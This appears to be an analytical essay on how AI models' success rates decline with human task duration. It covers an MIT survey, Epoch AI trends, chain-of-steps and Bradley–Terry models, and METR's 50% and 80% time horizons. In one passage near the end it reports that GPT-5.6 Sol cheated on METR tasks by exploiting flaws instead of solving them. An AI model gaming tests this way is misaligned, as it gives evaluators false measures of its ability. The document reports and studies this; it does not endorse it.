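- reasoning before answering, in which a model writes out intermediate steps first
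- inference compute, the computation a model uses while producing an answer

If newer models write with a clearer layout and a more professional tone, raters might also score them higher by a similar amount on short and long tasks. This would look like a parallel shift even if the substance of the answers had improved less.

The difference between newer and older models fits the idea that long tasks need extra training in combining subtasks, because developers were using more reinforcement learning by 2025. But most of the other changes between the older and newer models could explain the result equally well.

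Several of these changes arrived together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend line on four measures of capability. On three of them (a general index of benchmark scores, METR's 50% time horizon and a mathematics index), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

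In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the general index and the best non-reasoning models gain 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was almost 5 points above that of the non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

Epoch AI cautions against crediting reasoning with the whole difference. Developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced written reasoning within the same few months. A break in the trend at that point cannot show which of these changes caused it.

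The survey has the same problem, because its split by date is almost identical to Epoch AI's split by reasoning. For its update, Epoch counted every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones. Those seven include two of the survey's newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of its 16 older ones. The survey's other newer models all came out after the cutoff. Epoch's rule is a simplification, however, because some of the models it counts as reasoning models, such as Llama 4 Scout, normally answer directly.

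The acceleration Epoch found may not apply to the work in the survey. The three measures that showed it consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easier to use. The fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, though it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The survey's bills, lesson plans and leadership programmes are harder to check automatically, so reinforcement learning may have contributed less to the newer models' lead there than to their lead in mathematics. None of Epoch's measures shows how the gains vary with task length within a set of tasks.

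### Inference compute as a rival explanation

Some of the difference between old and new models may come from how much computation they use per answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from three successive generations much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them revise and resubmit their answers. They also used earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks.

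The effect varied greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added 12 points. On two software benchmarks, raising the usual budgets added about 1 point or less.

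Newer models usually made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving relatively early, while later ones generally kept improving, although the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The size of a generation's lead can therefore depend on the budget, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at equal budgets across a wide range.

Mertens and colleagues gave every model the same prompt but used each one's default settings, so the amount of computation could differ between models. A newer model that wrote thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before its 700-word answer would have had an advantage over an older one that answered at once. The survey includes GPT-5 with and without its thinking mode. Comparing those two would come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, but the published regressions do not include that comparison.

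It is unclear how much extra computation would help on tasks like the survey's. The most similar benchmark in the inference study is probably HealthBench, which asks for written answers to medical questions. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on that benchmark. This suggests that enormous budgets would not have changed the survey's results much, but it is little evidence of the effect of the first few thousand tokens, where the surveyed models probably differed most.

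The study also shows that newer models do not always improve evenly across tasks. The additional problems they solved were concentrated among the harder ones on the cybersecurity challenges, FrontierMath and a set of command-line tasks, but not on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam. The first pattern resembles a flattening rotation and the second a parallel shift, but the comparison is loose. McFadyen and colleagues measured difficulty by how often models solved a problem, not by how long it takes a person. They also measured gains as changes in the share of problems solved, which has little room to rise on easy problems.

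### Models released since the survey

The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, so the data cannot show whether the parallel pattern has continued since then. Mertens and colleagues describe the July 2026 data as the first wave of a larger collection, but they do not appear to have published a later wave by early December 2026. A second wave would cover more of the 11,536 eligible tasks but might not include newer models, since the researchers had already generated answers from the original 41.

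The newer models are considerably more capable than the older ones. On Epoch AI's general index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This 12-point gain is slightly larger than the gain among the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

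## What a chain of dependent steps predicts for each pattern

Mertens and colleagues derive their logistic curve by treating a task as a chain of critical steps, each dependent on the ones before it, in which one fatal error spoils the whole result. Longer tasks have longer chains, so an AI model is more likely to make a fatal error before the end. This account can explain the parallel shift between older and newer models, but it needs a further assumption to explain the rotation between smaller and larger ones.

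### From a chain of steps to a success curve

The derivation starts with N, the number of critical steps in a task. For a task that takes a person T hours,

N = N0 · T^γ

Here N0 is the number of critical steps in a one-hour task, and γ (gamma) controls how fast that number grows with duration. If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If γ is 0.5, it has only about three times as many, and much of the extra work is not part of the chain.

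A model can complete some number of critical steps, B, before its first fatal error. This number varies, and the researchers assume that its logarithm is

log10 B = η + ε

The parameter η (eta) is the model's robustness, and a model with η = 2 typically sustains 100 steps. The random term ε follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than a normal distribution. The parameter σ (sigma) is the spread of ε, and half of all values lie within 1.1σ of zero.

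The model succeeds if B is at least as large as N. For a logistic distribution, the log-odds of this happening equal the distance between η and log10 N, divided by σ:

logit p = (η − log10 N) / σ

Since log10 N is log10 N0 + γ · log10(T), this becomes

logit p = (η − log10 N0) / σ − (γ / σ) · log10(T)

The result is the straight line that researchers fit to success data, with level (η − log10 N0) / σ and slope −γ/σ. In the full version, γ and N0 can differ between job families, and another term lets all models do better in some families than in others.

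The curve is exactly logistic only because ε has a logistic distribution. If fatal errors arrived at a constant rate along the chain, the curve would have a slightly different shape. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve of that kind, and success again declined slowly with duration. They call the derivation "one possible (plausible) micro-foundation" and stress that their measured curves do not depend on it.

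### How each parameter moves the curve

In an invented example, a one-hour task has 10 critical steps, γ is 1, η is 2 and σ is 0.5. The table shows what happens if the model can sustain twice as many steps, which raises η to 2.3, or if σ shrinks to 0.4 instead.

| Human task duration | Critical steps | Original model | η raised to 2.3 | σ reduced to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 88% | 93% | 92% |
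| 10 hours | 100 | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 12% | 20% | 8% |

Raising η adds 0.6 to the log-odds in every row, which is a parallel shift. Reducing σ makes the model succeed more often on chains shorter than its typical limit and less often on longer ones, so the curve steepens around its 50% point. A larger γ also steepens the curve, but around the one-hour task, because N0 fixes the number of steps there.

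Mertens and colleagues explain progress over time through η alone, assuming that robustness rises by a fixed amount, ρ (rho), with each year of release date. The log-odds of success then rise by ρ/σ a year at every task length, while the slope stays at −γ/σ. In their words, newer models "extend the length of critical paths they can sustain". The number of steps a task of a given length requires does not change. This matches the survey, in which newer models had higher curves with almost the same slope.

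### Why the curve cannot count the steps

The slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so very different chains can produce the same curve. The slope for frontier models in the survey is −0.31. If the number of critical steps grows in proportion to task duration (γ = 1), σ has to be 3.2, which implies more erratic performance than any real model shows. A model that typically sustains 100 steps would break down before completing a single step in more than a quarter of cases, and would sustain over 300,000 steps in about another quarter.

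The slope on METR's software tasks, about −2, is easier to interpret. If γ = 1, then σ is 0.5, and half of all attempts end within a factor of 3.5 of the typical number of steps. If σ were also 0.5 in the survey, γ would be only 0.15, so a task ten times as long would have just 43% more critical steps. That is plausible for tasks whose answers must all fit into 700 words.

The same ambiguity affects the rate of progress. The survey's yearly gain of 0.41 in log-odds means that the number of steps a frontier model can sustain grows 22-fold a year if γ = 1, but by only 60% a year if σ = 0.5. Both versions fit the data equally well.

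In practice, σ also includes the effects of variation unrelated to chains, such as disagreement between raters, errors in the estimated durations and differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the difficulty of each software task separately from its length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% time horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. It fell to 0.8 minutes when Moss averaged over the easy and hard tasks of each length, because the hard ones lower the success rate. A METR researcher replied that accounting for differences in difficulty, and for noise in the human times, would make the fitted slopes steeper. A steeper slope corresponds to a smaller σ in the chain model. A curve across tasks therefore combines errors within a task with differences between tasks, and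 Zhao argues that it cannot identify how failures arise.

The formula for N is also an approximation. If difficulty depends on the number of critical steps, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks means that γ is close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes and larger outside that range, so a single γ is an average.

### What could produce the rotation

The chain model has no parameter that could make larger models' curves steeper. γ depends on the job family, not the model, and σ is the same for every model, so two models can differ in level but not in slope. In the survey, however, the slope is steeper for large models (−0.318) than for small ones (−0.226).

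One remedy is to let σ depend on the model. If γ stays fixed, σ has to be 29% smaller for large models than for small ones (27% with the April coefficients). Large models would then be more consistent, with fewer early failures on short chains.

Explaining the difference between small and large models takes both a smaller σ and a higher η. A smaller σ alone would leave the 50% point unchanged, but that point rises from about 38 hours for small models to about 195 hours for large ones. If only σ had changed, large models would succeed on 68% of 10-minute tasks, compared with 73% in the survey. They would succeed on 45% of 10,000-minute tasks, slightly fewer than small models, compared with 51% in the survey. Greater consistency would account for roughly half of large models' 0.44 lead in log-odds on 10-minute tasks, and greater robustness for the other half.

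The other remedy is to let γ depend on the model, with a value 41% higher for large models. Although γ describes how the tasks are built, it could vary between models because a capable model may handle as one step what a weaker model has to do in several. Large models would have a higher γ if they merged steps this way mainly on short tasks. If σ is 0.5 for both groups, the survey's results look as if large models faced 40% fewer critical steps than small ones on 10-minute tasks, but only 17% fewer on 10,000-minute tasks.

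A rotation can also appear with σ and γ unchanged if large models have a bigger advantage in occupations with short tasks. The chain model leaves this out because it makes a job family easier or harder by the same amount for every model. The survey's slopes are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### An illustration with knowledge and endurance

The chain model treats every failure as a broken chain. Some failures have a simpler cause, such as a fact that the model does not know. A second invented example separates the two:

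success rate = q · 2^(−T/h)

Here q is the chance that the model has the knowledge a task needs, and h is the model's endurance. The second factor follows Toby Ord's suggestion in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) that an AI agent's chance of completing a task halves with each additional h hours the task would take a human. This would happen if the task consisted of many equal steps, each with the same independent chance of failure. Without q, the half-life h is also the 50% time horizon.

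Suppose that q is 0.70 and h is 16 hours. The table shows how much the log-odds of success rise after three different improvements.

| Human task duration | Original success rate | q raised to 0.80 | h doubled to 32 hours | q raised to 0.80 and h to 22 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 70% | +0.54 | almost 0 | +0.54 |
| 4 hours | 59% | +0.36 | +0.23 | +0.51 |
| 16 hours | 35% | +0.21 | +0.60 | +0.55 |
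| 32 hours | 18% | +0.16 | +0.93 | +0.66 |

Better knowledge alone produces an outward rotation. On very short tasks, missing knowledge is almost the only cause of failure, so raising q removes a third of failures. On 16-hour tasks, the failure rate falls only from 65% to 60%, because the model often fails for lack of endurance even when it has the knowledge it needs.

Better endurance alone produces the opposite, a flattening rotation. Only a combination of the two comes close to a parallel shift, and only in some proportions. For example, if h doubled while q rose to 0.80, the gain at 16 hours would be 0.88, well above the 0.54 on very short tasks.

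In the survey, the difference between large and small models resembles the effect of raising q, as we would expect if larger models mainly know more. But raising q multiplies the success rate by the same factor at every task length, and the survey's curves rotate somewhat more than this would produce. Large models succeeded 1.15 times as often as small ones on 10-minute tasks. The same factor at 10,000 minutes would give them a lead of 0.28 in log-odds, but the fitted curves give 0.17. The corresponding difference in slope is only about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to rule out this explanation.

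A greater weakness of the illustration is that q does not depend on duration, although a week-long project probably requires more knowledge than a five-minute one. If each step needs its own piece of knowledge, a model that knows more will also complete more steps of the chain, so its success on long tasks will rise too.

METR (2026) used a much milder version of q in one of the alternative curves it tried, multiplying the fitted success rate by 0.995 because people also fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. To test how much failures on short tasks affect the fit, METR also changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which implies that the slope steepened from about −1.4 to about −2.1. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones,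 and those on longer tasks were unchanged. A rotation in a fitted curve can therefore come entirely from fewer failures on short tasks.

### Does a parallel shift point to training in combining steps?

Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks need extra training in combining their parts. Reinforcement learning could provide that training. Larger models would then be better mainly at the parts, while newer models would also have had more practice combining them. The researchers do not test this interpretation.

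The size rotation is some reason to treat combining steps as a separate skill. If larger models made fewer errors per step and the steps were independent, long tasks should have gained at least as much as short ones. For example, halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% adds 0.72 to the log-odds of success on a 10-step task and 0.98 on a 100-step task. Larger models in the survey gained less on long tasks, so something other than independent errors seems to limit their gains. The cause could be difficulty combining steps, but it could also be the lack of room in a 700-word answer or lenient raters who miss faults in long plans.

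The parallel shift between older and newer models is weaker evidence. Training that helped only with combination should do little for tasks with nothing to combine. Its gains should grow with the length of the chain, which would flatten the curve, as doubling h does in the illustration. For the shift to be parallel, something else must have improved short tasks by about as much as long tasks improved.

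The training explanation can still fit the numbers. In the regression that includes both size and release period, newer models gained 0.28 on 10-minute tasks. If that gain came from the same kind of improvement that larger models show, it would shrink to 0.14 on 1,000-minute tasks and 0.07 on 10,000-minute tasks. The newer models actually gained 0.33 and 0.36 at those lengths, which leaves 0.19 and 0.29 for training in combination to explain. This remainder grows with task length, as the training explanation predicts, but only because the calculation assumes that the newer models' other improvements help less on longer tasks. If those improvements helped equally at every length, there would be no remainder.

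The chain model seems to suggest the opposite. It produces a parallel shift from η alone, and η measures how long a chain an AI model can sustain. This is because even short tasks fail from broken chains in the chain model, which is realistic for some tasks in the survey. To write the restaurant bills, an AI model has to apply the discount, split the dish and then calculate the tax, and a mistake in the discount carries through to the total. If most failures on short tasks are of this kind, training in combination could help at every length.

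Even then, a higher η would not show that such training was responsible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where each step has the same small, independent chance of error. The number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate is then inversely proportional to its error rate. At a 50% success rate, a model with a 1% error rate can complete about 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate about 138. Making fewer mistakes in individual steps therefore raises η, just as getting better at combining them does. The parallel shift is compatible with the training explanation but is at best indirect evidence for it.

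### The hardest step instead of the number of steps

A long task may instead be difficult because it is more likely to contain one very hard part. Jacob Hilton builds a model on this idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's half-life proposal. The Bradley–Terry model of contests such as chess games gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths.

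Hilton treats a task as a contest between the task and the AI. The task draws n_T random numbers, which stand for the difficulties of its subtasks. The AI draws n_M numbers from the same distribution, and it succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. The highest of all the numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance of success is

p = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

An AI with 60 draws thus succeeds at a task with 20 draws 75% of the time. The log-odds of success are ln(n_M) − ln(n_T). If n_T is proportional to the task's duration, the log-odds fall by exactly 1 for each natural-log unit of duration, or by 2.3 for each tenfold increase. This slope is the same for every AI because a better AI differs only in n_M.

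To test this, Hilton ran METR's code on 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their slopes ranged from −0.71 to −1.13 per natural-log unit, with an average of about −0.86. Their levels varied far more. At a task length of one minute, the log-odds of success ranged from −2.3 for GPT-2 to 4.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which correspond to success rates of 9% and 98%. Hilton attributes the slightly shallow slopes to errors in the measured durations. Hilton's figures probably also reflect a penalty in METR's code that made every curve a little shallower until METR removed it in March 2026.

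Later tests on software tasks support a single slope for all models. When METR held out groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them, a single slope gave better predictions than separate slopes. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a single slope predicted better. The true slopes may still differ, but any differences seem too small, or too hard to estimate, to improve predictions on these tasks.

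Hilton's formula is a special case of the chain model, with γ = 1 and σ = 0.43. A logistic curve therefore cannot show whether models fail because long tasks have many steps or because they have one very hard step. The survey's slope of −0.27 is far too shallow for this special case. A tenfold increase in duration would have to raise n_T by only about 31% to match that slope.

The rotation is a bigger problem for Hilton's model than the shallow slope, because the model predicts a parallel shift from scale as well as from release date. Fogelson and colleagues describe how, in board games such as Hex and Connect Four, a program's Bradley–Terry strength grows as a power of the computation used to train it. If n_M behaves the same way, training with more computation adds the same amount to the log-odds at every task length. Models with more parameters are usually trained with more computation,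 so their curves should have moved up in parallel.

Both Hilton and Ord regard their models as simplifications. Hilton notes that the half-life model leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small errors, while his Bradley–Terry version leaves out failures on anything but the hardest subtask. In a reply to Hilton, Ord suggested a model in which an agent must pass every subtask in turn, with a different chance of success at each. The half-life model would be the limiting case where all the subtasks are equally hard, and Hilton's would be the limiting case where the hardest subtask decides the outcome.

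A mixture of this kind could explain the survey's rotation without a separate skill at combining subtasks. Larger models might be much better at moderately hard subtasks but hardly better at the hardest ones. Success rates would then rise a lot on short tasks, which seldom contain one of the hardest subtasks, but only a little on long tasks, which usually contain at least one, however well the model combined the parts.

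## METR's software tasks: slopes and the 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's software tasks offer a separate check on the parallel shift between older and newer models. An AI agent must complete each task by working at a computer over many steps, instead of writing one short answer. The models METR tested also span a much longer period than the MIT survey covers. They run from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026.

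### A separate curve for each model

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks to make the original suite of 170. The first has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second has 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the third has seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

An agent is a language model plus a program that lets it run commands and read the results. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts. On tasks with graded scores, an attempt counted as a success if it reached roughly the level expected of a human professional.

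METR then fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results. Tasks from a large group of similar tasks count for less, so that no one group dominates. Each fit produces a 50% horizon and a slope. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, so any error in the slope also affects the 80% horizon.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

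### Equal doubling times from 2019 to 2025

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon throughout. Because the ratio of the two horizons depends only on the slope, their nearly equal growth rates mean the slope stayed about the same and the curve shifted in parallel.

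About 2,250 days separate GPT-2 from o3, the newest model in the study, so even a small difference in growth would have been visible. At these rates, the 50% horizon would have doubled 10.9 times and the 80% horizon 11.0 times, narrowing a fivefold gap only to about 4.5-fold. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 228 days, it would have fallen a full doubling behind the 50% horizon. The gap would have grown from fivefold to tenfold, and the slope would have flattened from −2.0 to −1.4.

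The 95% confidence interval for the 50% doubling time, 166 to 240 days, is wider than this difference. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which should affect both horizons similarly.

Models also grew much larger over these years. In the MIT survey, larger models had steeper curves, so size alone might have steepened METR's curves too. Either that effect does not occur in software tasks or other improvements offset it. METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because model size, training and tool use all changed together.

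Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1, released about a year later, did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. Better recovery from mistakes should help most on long tasks, so if the curves moved in parallel, something else must have helped on short ones. Kwa and colleagues also credit better reasoning and tool use, which could help on tasks of any length.

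### Slopes of successive models

An average over six years can hide a recent change, so the table lists slopes for individual models, calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons that METR reported for each. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | Tasks in suite | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Implied slope |
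|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 228 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 37 seconds | 5.7 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 228 | about 4 | 29 seconds | about 8 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 170 | 56 (28–94) | 15 minutes | 3.7 | −2.4 |
| o3 | 170 | 94 (48–165) | 20 minutes | 4.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 138 (68–281) | 25 minutes | 5.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 170 | 173 (81–411) | 32 minutes | 5.4 | −1.9 |
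| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 289 (110–1,268) | 27 minutes | 10.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 320 (170–729) | 42 minutes | 7.6 | −1.6 |

The intervals are for the 50% horizons. They can't be converted directly into intervals for the slopes, because the errors in a model's 50% and 80% horizons are related. All the figures predate a March 2026 correction that made the curves slightly steeper.

The slopes are fairly shallow for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, steeper for the models of early 2025, and shallow again for Claude Opus 4.5. The early shallow slopes may come from a flat stretch in difficulty across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the range where models of that period went from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this flat stretch, the 50% horizons of six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, some to values outside METR's 95% intervals.

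### The Claude Opus 4.5 discrepancy

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. METR attributed the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter success curve, since the model did particularly well on longer tasks.

If the fitted curves of these two models are taken literally, they cross at about 49 minutes. Opus 4.5 would succeed on 43% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 30% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but on 88% of ten-minute tasks, compared with 91%. This would be a flattening rotation, and it would not depend on the choice of scale because the curves cross well inside the range of task lengths that METR tested.

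The result started a debate that continued into 2026 over whether the two horizons had stopped moving together. If they had, recent training might have made models better at long tasks without making them more reliable on short ones. Training that mainly teaches models to combine subtasks would be expected to produce this pattern.

The result may also have come from a few unusual tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. A logistic curve cannot fall and then rise, so the fitted curve runs through the middle of such results with a shallow slope. Critics noted that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, many of them in cybersecurity. A model weak in cybersecurity could therefore look weak at tasks of that length.

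Using the enlarged suite, METR raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon slightly, to 320 minutes. In a discussion of Moss's reanalysis, a METR researcher put the new 80% horizon, apparently for the same model, at 42 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons thus fell from about 11 to about 8, although the model had not changed. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on this suite grew 91-fold and the 80% horizon 68-fold, so the two grew at fairly similar rates over almost three years.

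METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, reopened the question. The time horizon was 14.5 hours at 50% success and 63 minutes at 80%, a 14-fold gap. After a correction in March, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advised against taking the exact figure literally, because the task suite had few very long tasks and the best models could already do most of them.

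### How much the slope depends on the analysis

In its March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, METR re-estimated the time horizons of Opus 4.6 in several ways. It reported some results as percentage changes, so a few of the horizons below are approximate.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 | −1.2 |
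| After the March correction | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 | −1.4 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 8 | −1.5 |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 | −1.8 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task times | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5 | −1.9 |
| All tasks, one slope shared by all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 5 | −1.9 |

The same model can thus have an unusually flat curve or an ordinary one, depending on choices that are all defensible except the original, mistaken penalty on steep slopes. That penalty, which METR removed in March, had flattened every curve and lengthened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter.

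Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so a result that a curve predicts to be very unlikely counts heavily against that curve. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% reduces the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by 6.9, while a failure near the model's horizon, where the predicted rate is 50%, reduces it by only 0.7. The fitted curve therefore flattens to make failures on easy tasks less improbable. This is why the slope steepened so much when METR experimented with counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success.

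Failures on easy tasks would affect the curve less if the suite had more long tasks to constrain the other end. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon dropped by 40%. METR found that the drop was largely explained by a handful of machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at such problems and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon.

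Repeated attempts do little to make up for the shortage of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are. An agent that has failed a task several times will probably fail it again, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

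#### Errors in the task times

The durations of the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. In its March analysis, METR calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

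Errors of this size bias the time horizons as well as blurring the curve. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, since overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. Models succeed more often on the overestimated tasks because they are shorter than recorded, and this lengthens the 50% horizon of the strongest models. Some tasks recorded as short are actually longer, and failures on these shorten the 80% horizon.

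To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more random error to the durations, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to a dataset with no error to get the adjusted figures in the table. These figures are very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain increased the 50% horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

The adjusted ratio of 6 for Opus 4.6 also can't be compared directly with the unadjusted ratios of earlier models. The same adjustment raised those models' 80% horizons but barely changed their 50% horizons, so their curves would become steeper too. Errors in task times therefore explain part of the unusual flatness of Opus 4.6's curve, but its true slope may still differ from those of earlier models.

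In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable, and rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, but the public data could not settle this. If it did, the recorded times of long tasks would be too short, which would compress the long end of the time axis. The newest models' curves would then look steeper than they are, which would hide any flattening.

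#### Choice of curve

In its March analysis, METR also tried other curve shapes, including curves with a ceiling below 100%, curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and smooth fits with no fixed formula. Reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons and often raised their 80% horizons, which would narrow the gap between the two.

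### Did later models confirm the change?

The raw fit for Opus 4.6 repeated the pattern of Opus 4.5, but the evidence for a lasting separation of the two horizons is weak. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison included models up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, and a single slope still predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If recent models had much flatter curves, separate slopes should have predicted better, though a small or recent change could go undetected in a set of 26 models. In an undated statement on its measurements page, METR also describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar.

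Slopes for the models that followed are even harder to measure. METR warns on its page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228 tasks. Only five of those tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Researchers need both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to estimate its slope, and the suite has almost no tasks that the strongest models usually fail.

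Cheating also complicated METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in some tasks instead of solving them. According to Metavert, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

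In November 2026, METR published results for the latest public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated suite has much longer tasks, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures show that progress is still fast, but a single time horizon for each model cannot show whether the success curve has rotated.

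### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Moss's reanalysis distinguishes a typical horizon, for tasks of average difficulty for their length, from a marginal horizon, for a task picked at random from all those of a given length. The two agree at 50% success, where easy and hard tasks balance out, but differ at 80%. At that level, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it, because an easy task can add at most 20 percentage points.

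For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for all tasks, compared with METR's 15 minutes. With a 50% horizon of about an hour, 21 minutes implies a slope of about −3, 0.8 minutes a slope of about −0.75, and 15 minutes a slope of about −2.4. The steepness of the curve therefore depends greatly on whether it describes average tasks or all tasks, even with the same model and data.

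Moss at first argued that METR calculates the typical horizon and so overstates by about a factor of ten what models can do at 80% success. METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the marginal horizon, because they fit it to all tasks of each length, both easy and hard. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR calculates the typical horizon, but did not accept that it calculates the marginal one.

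METR's reply about the size of the error is persuasive. A marginal success rate is the average success rate on tasks of a given length, and METR fits its curve directly to those results. Moss's much shorter horizons depend on an estimate of how widely difficulty varies. A statistician working with METR suggested that this estimate was too large because it included errors in the durations of tasks nobody had timed. The statistician's own model also calculated marginal horizons but treated timed and untimed tasks separately. For the best recent AI models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

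If difficulty varies equally at every task length, this variation flattens all models' curves by similar amounts and does not create a rotation. Moss likewise found that the choice of definition changed forecasts by only about a year or two, because it lowers the whole trend. But if difficulty varies more among long tasks than among short ones, newer models' curves will appear flatter because those models go from success to failure at longer task lengths. This is hard to rule out with only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

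### Why the MIT survey's slope is so much flatter

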